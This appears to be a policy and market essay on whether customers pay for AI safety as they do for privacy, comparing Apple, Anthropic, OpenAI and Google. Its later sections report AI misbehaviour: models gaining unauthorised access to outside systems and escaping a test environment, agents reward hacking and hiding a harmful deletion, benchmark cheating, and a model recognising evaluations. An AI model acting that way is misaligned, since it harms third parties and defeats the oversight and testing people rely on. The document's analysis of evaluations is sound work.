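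**The case for the plan.** In 2020 Apple made only 265 reports of abuse material to NCMEC, compared with about 547,000 from Google and more than 20 million from Facebook. The difference mostly reflects how hard each company looked, and Apple was barely looking. The planned method was also more private than ordinary scanning, in which a company's servers examine every photograph. Apple would have learned nothing about customers below the threshold. In principle, the system could also have worked with end-to-end encryption, which would have let Apple give up its keys to everyone's photographs and still catch some offenders.

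The most important objection was that the system could search for any image. A hash of a banned political cartoon looks no different from a hash of an abuse image, so only Apple's policy and its choice of who supplied the hashes would have kept the list to child abuse. Apple said it would refuse any government request to expand the list. But in 2016 it had argued that a court that could make it write one piece of software could make it write others, and critics now used the same argument against it. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha of Princeton University, who had built a similar system, wrote in the Washington Post that the technology was dangerous for this reason.

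Apple offered to publish a fingerprint of the scrambled list of hashes, so that users could confirm that every phone had the same one, and to let outside auditors compare the list with what the organisations had supplied. These checks would have made it hard to target one person secretly, but they would not have helped if a law required Apple to add hashes for everyone.

Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer extracted a version of NeuralHash from an existing iPhone system, and others quickly produced pairs of unrelated pictures with the same hash. An attacker might therefore have sent somebody harmless-looking pictures that counted as matches. Apple answered that this was not the final version and that the second hash would catch such false matches. An attacker would also have needed to get about 30 of the pictures into the victim's iCloud library and past a human reviewer, so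 this objection was weaker than the one about governments.

Many people objected simply because their own phone would be checking their photos for evidence against them. Apple stressed that the check applied only to photos being uploaded to iCloud and that anyone could avoid it by turning off iCloud Photos, which meant that careful offenders could too.

More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to drop the plan, and Apple postponed it on 3 September, less than a month after announcing it. In December 2022 Apple told WIRED that it had abandoned the plan. On the same day it announced Advanced Data Protection, optional end-to-end encryption that covers photos. By August 2023 Apple had adopted its critics' main argument. Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy, wrote that month to Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, that searching for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk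 surveillance". Child-safety campaigners were angry, and in December 2024 victims of abuse sued Apple for failing to look for images of it.

Apple never carried out the plan, so it did not break a promise to any customer. The plan would have conflicted with the slogan about what stays on the iPhone, unless a picture being uploaded to iCloud counts as already leaving the phone. But outsiders were able to stop the plan because Apple announced it and explained it in technical detail before using it. Apple neither announced nor explained the Siri reviews in advance.

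### Whose computers answer Siri?

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini models. In their joint statement (Google, 2026), the companies said that Apple's AI features would "continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute". At the time, Private Cloud Compute consisted of Apple-designed servers in Apple's own data centres. Five months later, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres and kept the name.

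Siri requests can now go to three places. The phone answers simple ones itself. Harder ones go to Apple's own servers, and those that need complex reasoning, or several actions in different apps, go to Apple-controlled software on NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud. So Apple does process some Siri users' data in Google's data centers, although the design is meant to stop Google from reading it.

The protection depends on checking what software each server is running. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) notes that one of the chips at the base of these checks is Google's own Titan. Customers might doubt that Google's chip can prove Google has no access to their data. Apple says that, for any component that could leak data, hardware from at least two independent suppliers must verify the software, so compromising one supplier's hardware would not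 be enough.

Accounts of the models differ. The Next Web describes a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside an AI model. iPhone in Canada (2026) reports that Apple's head of AI, Amar Subramanya, called the models custom-built and said Apple had refined them using Gemini's output. Either way, Apple says the requests do not go to Google's consumer Gemini service. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* cites a Bloomberg report that Apple pays Google about $1 billion a year for the technology, roughly a twentieth of what Google pays Apple for searches.

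The January statement was literally true, but only because Apple later widened the meaning of "Private Cloud Compute". Apple disclosed the change in June and added a pop-up about Google Cloud in July, so customers could find out. That makes this a milder case than the App Store's analytics setting.

Apple says it does not train its models on users' private data. In *Apple's AI pitch will live or die by its privacy promise*, Preston (2026) points out that Apple hardly needs to, because Google has already trained Gemini with the help of its own users' data. As with search, Apple can keep its promise to its own customers while benefiting from what another company collects.

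### Does Apple still protect people better than its rivals?

Apple's defenders can accept most of these charges and still recommend an iPhone, because customers can only choose among the companies that exist. When the Guardian exposed the Siri reviews, contractors for Amazon and Google were also listening to recordings. Comparative measurements support this defence on some points, but not all.

In 2021, Douglas Leith, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin, recorded the data that an iPhone and a Google Pixel sent to their makers. In the first ten minutes after starting up, the Pixel sent Google about 1 megabyte, roughly 24 times as much as the iPhone sent Apple (about 42 kilobytes). The gap was similar when the phones were idle. Google disputed his method. The volume of data is also a crude measure of privacy, because a home address is smaller than a crash report. Leith also found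 that the iPhone sent Apple details of other devices on the same network, and that both phones kept sending data after the user had opted out.

Konrad Kollnig and colleagues at Oxford compared 12,000 iPhone apps with 12,000 Android apps from before Apple's App Tracking Transparency rule took effect. They found widespread tracking on both systems and concluded that neither was clearly better for privacy. Apple's privacy claims were therefore better supported for its own conduct than for the apps on its phones.

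Apple's privacy lead seems widest in AI. Preston reports that Google keeps Gemini conversations for 18 months by default, that OpenAI trains on users' chats unless they opt out, and that Anthropic may keep data it uses for training for up to five years in a form meant not to identify anyone. Apple says it records only details such as a request's size and how long it took. This comparison is of the companies' stated policies, not their behaviour. Google has a system much like Apple's Private Cloud Compute but has been less clear about which requests use it.

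The evidence supports the claim that Apple usually collects less data about its customers than Google does. Apple promises more than that in its slogans, and because it makes those promises in absolute terms, it is fair to hold the company to them.

### Did the charges cost Apple anything?

Apple's sales had no obvious drop after any of these episodes. Compared with a year earlier, iPhone revenue was down 12% in the quarter before the Siri story, down 9% in the quarter that included it, and up 8% in the next. It rose 47% in the quarter of the photo-scanning announcement, largely because Apple had released its new phones later than usual the year before.

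These figures can rule out a disastrous loss but not a moderate one. If the photo-scanning plan had driven away 1% of iPhone buyers that quarter, Apple would have lost about $390 million, four times the Siri settlement, but the loss would have been undetectable beside a 47% increase. A customer who lost trust in Apple in 2021 might also have kept the phone until 2024 and then left for several reasons.

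The evidence on trust is just as thin. In a Washington Post–Schar School poll from November 2021, three months after the scanning announcement, 72% of American internet users had little or no trust in Facebook to handle their personal information responsibly. Apple received mixed marks, as did Google and Microsoft, while 53% trusted Amazon. Surprisingly, Apple did not stand out from Google despite years of advertising its privacy. But the poll measured opinion only once, so it cannot show whether Apple had lost trust that year.

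If customers punish Apple this lightly when its practices are exposed, its reputation gives it less reason to be honest than its advertising suggests. Yet Apple suspended the Siri reviews in about a week and postponed photo scanning in less than a month, which suggests its managers expected losses if they did nothing. Sales may have held up partly because Apple backed down so quickly. The search deal has lasted more than twenty years despite steady criticism, but ending it would have cost Apple far more than changing how it reviewed recordings.

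## Would customers pay for AI safety as they might for privacy?

Apple's privacy promises concern the customer's own data. AI safety often protects people the customer will never meet, and buyers have much less reason to pay for that.

### What Anthropic tells its customers

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company against a charter to develop AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its goals include solving the technical problems of AI safety and getting the law to support safe practice across the industry. Everyone would benefit if these goals were met, whether or not they bought anything from Anthropic, so the goals alone give a customer no reason to choose Claude.

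Anthropic talks to business customers mostly about their data. In September 2026 it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system for detecting misuse of its most capable models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) includes more than a dozen endorsements from banks, software companies and others, and nearly all praise control over data. Wells Fargo, for example, likes keeping the logs in its own environment under its own encryption keys. None of the endorsements mentions biological weapons, although the system is partly meant to catch people trying to develop them. Anthropic chose the quotations, so they are better evidence of what it thinks will sell than of what customers care about.

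Anthropic's consumer campaign of February 2026 was about advertising. Its four films, which Fortune lists as "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation", all used the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Muse by Clios' *You Won't Find Ads In Claude AI, Says Anthropic's Big Game Ad* describes two of them. In the one shown during the Super Bowl, a man asks how to get a six-pack quickly, and his AI recommends insoles that will make him look taller. In the other, a man wants to communicate better with his mother, and the AI gives sensible advice, then promotes a dating site for young men and older women.

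Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* illustrates its argument against advertising with a user who mentions trouble sleeping. A chatbot with advertising has a reason to look for something to sell as well as for the cause. Even ads kept separate from the answers would reward the company for keeping people in conversation longer than they need. Privacy is only a supporting argument, and safety barely comes up, apart from a remark that models may reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and that advertising incentives could affect a model in unpredictable ways.

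The campaign therefore advertised freedom from commercial influence. The films warned viewers about bad advice rather than disaster, although an assistant that secretly works for an advertiser could count as a small example of an AI system with the wrong goals.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the films dishonest. They showed a practice that OpenAI had already ruled out. According to Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'*, the company had said that it would label ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. Like Apple's films, these criticized another company's business model.

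### Who benefits from each kind of safety

| Safety feature | Example of the harm it prevents | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | An AI agent deletes the wrong files | The customer |
| Data protection | A thief reads a law firm's prompts | The customer and its clients |
| Resistance to malicious instructions | Hidden text on a web page makes an agent forward private emails | The customer |
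| Detection of stolen logins | A criminal uses a company's account to attack another company | The customer and the criminal's targets |
| Refusal to help with weapons | A user gets help making a pathogen | Other people |
| Keeping a model under human control | A very capable system pursues goals nobody gave it | Everyone, including the customer |

An example shows why the features near the bottom of the table are hard to sell. Suppose a safety measure costs an AI company $5 per customer and prevents $20 of expected harm, of which $1 would fall on the customer and $19 on other people. The measure produces a net gain of $15 per customer, but a self-interested buyer gains only $1 from it. If the company adds $5 to its price, the buyer is $4 worse off and has a reason to choose a rival that skips the measure. If the company raises its price by only $1, it loses $4 on every customer.

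The buyer in this example understands the measure and believes that it works, so better information would not change the decision.

Customers would still have a reason not to buy the measure even if the other $19 of harm fell entirely on fellow customers. If all of them bought it, each would pay $5 and avoid $20 of harm. But any one of them could do better by letting the others pay, which would save that customer $5 and expose them to only $1 more harm. The same people could sensibly refuse to buy the measure and then vote for a law requiring it. People may therefore strongly support AI regulation in opinion polls and still pay no premium for safety.

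Some safeguards make a product worse for the buyer. Anthropic kept its Fable 5 model from answering some questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and sent them to an older model instead. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's estimate that this happened in under 5% of sessions. A biologist whose harmless question gets a worse answer is worse off so that strangers will be safer.

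### Privacy has externalities too

The contrast with privacy is easy to overstate, because one person's data often reveals something about other people. About 270,000 people installed the quiz app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but Facebook later said the firm might have obtained data on as many as 87 million people.

*Too Much Data* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, shows how the price people accept for their data can understate how much they value privacy. Suppose Ben values keeping his health secret from a company at $10. His sister then gives the company her DNA, which reveals 80% of what it wanted to know about him. Refusing to share his own data now protects only $2 worth of privacy, so he will sell it for $3. An economist who observed only that price would wrongly conclude that Ben cared little about privacy. In the paper's model, each person's data adds less information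 once the company has data on similar people, so prices fall as more people share, and people can end up sharing more than is good for them as a group.

Privacy and safety for others therefore differ in degree. Sales depend on how much of the benefit goes to the buyer. If $8 of the $20 benefit in the earlier example had gone to the customer, as it might with a privacy measure, the company could easily have charged $5 for the measure, even though most of the benefit went to other people.

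Some buyers also pay to benefit others. For *Consumer Demand for the Fair Trade Label* (2015), Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira tested this with coffee in 26 American supermarkets. Sales of two popular coffees rose by almost 10% when they carried a Fair Trade label instead of an uninformative one. Sales of the more expensive labelled coffee held fairly steady when the shops raised its price by 8%, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% when its price rose by 9%.

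In the AI example, a buyer who cares about strangers will pay $5 for the measure if $1 plus some fraction of the other $19 comes to at least $5, which requires a fraction of at least 4/19, or about 21%. Somebody who minds $5 of harm to strangers as much as $1 of harm to themselves would pay only $4.80. Plenty of people may be more generous than that, but a company needs many of them to cover its costs.

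Each bag of Fair Trade coffee helps some farmers even if everyone else buys ordinary coffee. By contrast, a safeguard against weapons misuse prevents almost nothing if only conscientious customers choose it, because they were never going to make a weapon. The $20 is an average over a great many harmless customers and perhaps one dangerous one, who will not choose the safeguarded version. An AI company therefore has to impose the safeguard on every customer, including those who dislike it, and even then the dangerous customer may go to a competitor.

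### What business customers have chosen

The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule is the clearest case in which businesses had to choose between their own privacy and the safety of others. Anthropic said it needed the data because the most sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each conversation and then deletes it will miss the pattern. The new rule overrode earlier agreements under which Anthropic had kept no data.

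Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms could not adopt the models and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts. The following month, Anthropic announced its own redesign, which it doesn't charge for. Customers can now store the data in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software scans it and sends warnings to the customer's staff, so no one at Anthropic needs to read anything.

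More than 100 customers helped with the new design, which also protects them from stolen logins, and customers did not object to monitoring as such. Their concerns were partly legal and contractual, rather than simply a preference for privacy. A bank may have a legal duty to restrict who sees certain records, and adding a supplier that holds its data means notifying clients and rewriting contracts.

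But the episode weakens the hope that business customers will pay for the safety of others. The redesign was not ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use its models with no data retention until it was ready. Meanwhile, it went without the kind of detection it had called necessary, at least for those customers, whom it presumably considered low-risk. The new system also relies on customers to act on warnings about their own employees.

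Prices are a second source of evidence. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied developers' purchases of AI on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models, and on Microsoft's cloud service. They found that open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Closed models still handled about three-quarters of the text on OpenRouter in December 2025. Developers were apparently paying up to ten times as much for something the benchmarks didn't measure.

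Safety could be part of that, but the researchers suggest other explanations, including abilities that benchmarks miss, stronger brands, privacy concerns and better customer support. They could not separate these explanations. Other patterns in the data suggest that developers choose models for performance. None of the ten most-used models in December 2025 existed ten months earlier. In August 2025, xAI, which does not present itself as cautious, quickly took a large share of use from Google and Anthropic with a coding model. But developers on OpenRouter often work for young companies, and a hospital or bank might choose differently.

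Researchers could test whether customers would pay more for safety by offering firms the same model at different prices, with and without a credible certificate that it met a standard for protecting others. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which favours independent certification of AI, concedes that certificates may change little if buyers don't care enough. It argues that certificates came to matter in other industries because of market and policy conditions. In the example, a law that made the customer liable for $5 of the $19 would raise the customer's benefit from $1 to $6, and a selfish customer would then pay.

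### What consumers have chosen

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports the most useful experiment on consumers. In June 2026, 1,999 American users of AI assistants each made six choices between two imaginary subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied at random in price and three other features. People were 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan in which no human read their conversations, and about one point less likely to choose a plan for each extra dollar it cost, so the feature was worth roughly $11 a month.

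| Feature | Estimated value per month |
|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No use of conversations to train models | $2.97 |

These choices are hypothetical, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. About 80% of the same people said they were concerned about their data, but only 18% said they had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou works for Profound, a company that helps brands appear in AI answers.

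The ranking supports Anthropic's decision to advertise the absence of ads. But users' objection to staff reading their conversations is a problem for safety, because reading suspicious conversations is one way to catch people who misuse a model. Users might object less if staff read only the rare conversations that software had flagged, but the experiment did not include that option. It also did not include a feature that protects people other than the user, so it can't show what consumers would pay for one.

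*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes another experiment, in which participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to what a rational person should have offered, and people who used the personalised AI bid more than theory predicted. The label removed all risk, and participants could easily calculate what a leak would cost them. Real customers comparing the safety of chatbots have no such guarantee and can't easily calculate the harm a failure would cause them.

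General worry seems to be a poor predictor of who will pay. In a survey about AI agents, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people with greater privacy concerns were no more or less willing to pay for an agent. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept a monthly fee. If trust in AI leads people to subscribe, a company that frightens the public about AI may reduce demand for its own product.

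Anthropic's safety reputation does not seem to have reached far beyond its users. In Zou's survey, 76% of Claude's users placed it among the three assistants they trusted most. Among people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% did, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Google's Gemini among the equivalent groups. The survey took place four months after the Super Bowl films and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Using Claude may have made people trust it, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it.

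Claude gained many consumers in early 2026, and some writers have treated this as proof that safety attracts customers. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that the rush of downloads after the Pentagon dispute made the fit between Anthropic's mission and its market look "more real" than critics had assumed. The downloads are good evidence that some people reacted to the dispute. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude reached first place in American downloads on 28 February, the day after Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract. The app-data firm Sensor Tower found that people uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often that day as the day before. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons mostly protected people other than these consumers, so this may be the best available evidence of consumers rewarding an AI company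 for protecting others.

However, downloading one free app and deleting another costs nothing. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of users, found that people routinely keep two or three assistants and choose between them by task. Many of the newcomers may therefore have added Claude to the assistants they already used rather than replacing one. Some were probably also expressing a view of the Trump administration.

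The figures for paying customers are harder to interpret because several things happened at once. EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%* reported an 11% rise in Claude's daily users after the game, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT. Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* estimated that daily revenue from Claude's mobile app doubled to $545,000 at its peak, but monthly revenue had already tripled between March and December 2025, before the ads existed. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* attributes a doubling of paid subscriptions to a combination of new products, the advertising and the Pentagon dispute. Most new subscribers took the $20 plan, which cost the same as ChatGPT's standard plan, so they were not paying a premium.

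Claude had 75% more paying consumers in June than in January, according to card data in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). This was a smaller increase than the doubling reported in the spring. The two figures may count different things, but if they are comparable, some of the people who joined during the excitement had left by June.

### Can a company sell safety by warning about its own product?

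Apple can frighten customers about tracking without frightening them about iPhones, because it blames other companies for the tracking. When Anthropic warns that advanced AI could escape human control or help people make weapons, it is describing the kind of product it sells. Customers might therefore decide to avoid AI products altogether.

Carmakers have faced this problem since at least the 1950s. For its 1956 models, Ford advertised a set of safety features it called Lifeguard Design. Stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way in a crash were standard, and buyers could add seat belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet, which was advertising style and power, sold more cars. A line usually attributed to Henry Ford II was that Robert McNamara, the executive behind the campaign, was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars. Ford soon went back to advertising performance,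 and the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell.

The production figures do not support that lesson. Chevrolet had outsold Ford in 1955, before the campaign, and 1956 was a worse year for the whole industry. Ford's 1956 model-year output fell by about 3%, while Chevrolet's fell by about 8%. Nobody can tell from two companies in one year whether the campaign helped, but it clearly did not drive buyers away.

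Volvo built its reputation on safety. It introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, let other carmakers use the patent, and advertised its cars' strength in crashes for decades. Its example shows that safety can support a profitable brand, but Volvo has stayed small, with about 1% of the world's new cars, so it doesn't show that most buyers put safety first. Mark Dreyfus and Kip Viscusi (1995) studied the cars owned by nearly 3,000 American households and also found that people paid more for models with lower death rates. The extra amount they paid implied that they valued a life at $2.6 million to $3.7 million.

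A company can sell safety even if doing so reminds people that its kind of product is dangerous. Volvo benefited because drivers already knew about crashes from the newspapers. Its advertisements for strong cars told them little new about the danger and offered them protection from it. AI companies are in a similar position with everyday errors. Most businesses already know that chatbots make mistakes, so a company that promises fewer of them isn't revealing a new problem.

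Warnings about catastrophe are different, because many customers hear of the danger from the companies themselves. Even so, the warnings have not obviously hurt sales. In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public as too dangerous, while its annualised revenue had risen to $30 billion from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Fortune (2026) attributed the growth first to Claude Code and then to support after the Pentagon dispute. Such warnings also advertise how powerful the model is. Fortune noted that some people suspected Anthropic was holding Mythos back because it lacked the computing power to release it widely.

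The bigger obstacle is that choosing a cautious AI company does not protect a customer from a weapon that somebody builds with another company's model. A Volvo, by contrast, protects the people inside it even when another driver causes the crash.

Car buyers have paid for their own safety in ways that endangered other people. Michelle White estimated in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2004) that for each fatal crash people avoided by driving a large vehicle, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involved others, such as pedestrians and people in smaller cars. Protection for pedestrians has been much harder to sell than protection for passengers. Volvo fitted one of its models with an external airbag for pedestrians in 2012. But European carmakers redesigned their bonnets and bumpers largely because EU law began to require it after 2003, and because Euro NCAP, the main European crash-testing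 programme, made pedestrian protection part of its overall star rating in 2009.

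## Can customers check an AI company's safety claims?

Crash-test ratings could encourage carmakers to protect pedestrians because a laboratory can measure this by firing dummy heads and legs at a car's bonnet. AI safety is much harder to measure. A model can receive more kinds of request than anyone could test, and its worst failures may also be its rarest. Customers comparing AI companies have to rely on partial tests, many of them run by the companies themselves, and on policies those companies can change.

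### Why a test is weaker than encryption

End-to-end encryption prevents Apple from seeing any photograph it protects, including future ones, as long as the encryption is sound and the software works as Apple describes. Researchers can examine both conditions without seeing anyone's photographs.

Nobody can yet make a similar argument that a model will never help build a weapon, or that an agent will never delete the wrong files. Developers train billions of numbers instead of writing rules for a model's behaviour, and no one can work out from those numbers how the model will respond to every request. Testers therefore give the model a sample of tasks and count the failures.

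If a model completes 300 independent trials without failing, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would have only about a 5% chance of a clean record (0.99³⁰⁰). They cannot rule out a rate of 0.5%, which would produce a clean record 22% of the time. At a 1% failure rate, a model that handles a million requests a day would fail on 10,000 of them. As a rule of thumb, zero failures in n trials puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 3/n, so showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million clean trials.

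Even the 1% limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. It assumes independent trials, and three hundred versions of the same question are not independent. Someone who wants to misuse a model keeps trying requests until one works, rather than choosing them at random.

A sample of transcripts can easily miss rare failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. That search overlooked some transcripts, so the company didn't find the fourth case, from January 2026, until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A random sample of one million of those transcripts would have had a 99% chance of containing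 none of the four cases.

All four incidents happened in tests from one outside supplier. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet. An average failure rate over 481 million transcripts would be reassuringly small, but it would be almost useless for judging how Claude behaves in that situation.

### What buyers can read

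| Evidence | Who produces it | What it measures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | The AI company | A model's abilities, safeguards and behaviour in tests | Tests the company did not run, and details it withholds |
| Outside evaluations | Nonprofits, government institutes and testing firms | A model's behaviour and, more recently, the company's internal practices | Whatever the evaluators had no access to or time for |
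| Company safety ratings | Mainly campaign groups | Policies, governance and disclosure | Most of how the models behave in use |
| Certification | Accredited auditors | Whether the company follows a set of management procedures | Whether a particular model is safe |

A system card is a long document that a company publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also raises the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after cybersecurity incidents.

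A company has little reason to invent bad news about its product, so such an admission is more believable than praise. But Anthropic chose the tests and the wording, and a buyer cannot tell how much worse "low" is than "very low". The company also accepts that its tests often fail to settle how risky a model is. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that the science of evaluation could not yet provide "dispositive answers". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with real people would be better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

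Outside evaluators have less reason to flatter a model than its developer does, but until recently they saw little of how AI companies worked. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that they have mostly tested models through external interfaces shortly before release. Such tests miss dangers that arise earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

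In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies promised outsiders much deeper access. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything itself because some information would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive.

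Under this arrangement, the customer trusts METR instead of Anthropic. Anyone can download the software behind Apple's Private Cloud Compute, but a customer cannot repeat METR's work, so the evaluators' independence matters a great deal. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatures, says that evaluators should control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, and never accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also named as an evaluator, seems not to meet the second condition, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude.

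Others doubt that access will be enough. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the point in its title. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and still publish nothing a buyer can use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sensibly proposes that evaluators publicly try to verify or disprove each of the developer's specific safety claims. Buyers would then have something closer to the five requirements Apple set for Private Cloud Compute, which outsiders can check one by one.

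Ratings of whole companies are easier to read. The best known is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. A panel of experts grades companies on areas such as governance, information sharing and risk assessment. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, the highest overall grade, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Companies get credit for publishing policies, so one with good documents could outscore one with safer models.

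Customers learn the least about the model itself from certification. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An auditor checks that a company has procedures for identifying and handling risks, but the standard does not set a maximum failure rate. Technical standards for the most advanced models are at an earlier stage. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes work on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards".

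### Which agents cheat?

On 1 December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan gave buyers a new source of information by launching the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

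The reward-hacking test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
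| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI's best model cheated less than Anthropic's, although Anthropic markets itself on safety. The test is relevant to Anthropic's reputation for safety because Gray Swan classes reward hacking under loss of control, the danger Anthropic talks about most. But the result does not prove that reputation wrong, since it also concerns Anthropic's research, policies and safeguards against weapons.

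The gaps between models from the same company are more useful to a buyer, because a brand covers all of a company's models but safety can change with each release. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. On this measure, a buyer who chose Claude for its maker's reputation and used Opus 5 would have had a less trustworthy agent than one who chose Gemini 4 Neon.

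If AI companies' safety reputations keep differing from their test results, customers who buy on reputation will reward the wrong companies. A company that has made its agents more honest will gain nothing from the improvement unless buyers read the tests. Published rankings could correct this, as crash tests did for cars, but only if buyers can trust the rankings.

This result calls for caution because the margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its place among the leading models is uncertain, though error of that size could not explain its gap with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Repeating a scenario five times also adds less information than writing five new ones.

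The ranking also changes with the hazard. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A company whose agents read strangers' emails might reasonably care more about prompt injection than about reward hacking.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so developers cannot train on them, which also means outsiders cannot examine them. It says it pays for the public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but Gray Swan ranked an OpenAI model first, so a second laboratory should repeat the test before anyone treats the ranking as settled.

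Small changes to a test can also greatly change the results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Even then, eight models passed some tasks by cheating, and the warnings made four models cheat more. An earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from a similar benchmark. A buyer's level of concern could therefore depend on which of these figures they saw.

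Cheating by AI models is also difficult to count. AISI has used one AI model to look for cheating in the records of another, and it treats its results as lower limits because the first model may miss some cases.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and clean their exhaust properly only during one. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The laboratories measured the exhaust correctly, but their results did not apply to ordinary driving.

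AI models can produce a similar gap without anyone planning it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on pre-release tests of models, including an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, that model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The model may not have believed this or behaved differently because of it, but AISI could observe very few cases in which it had not considered the possibility.

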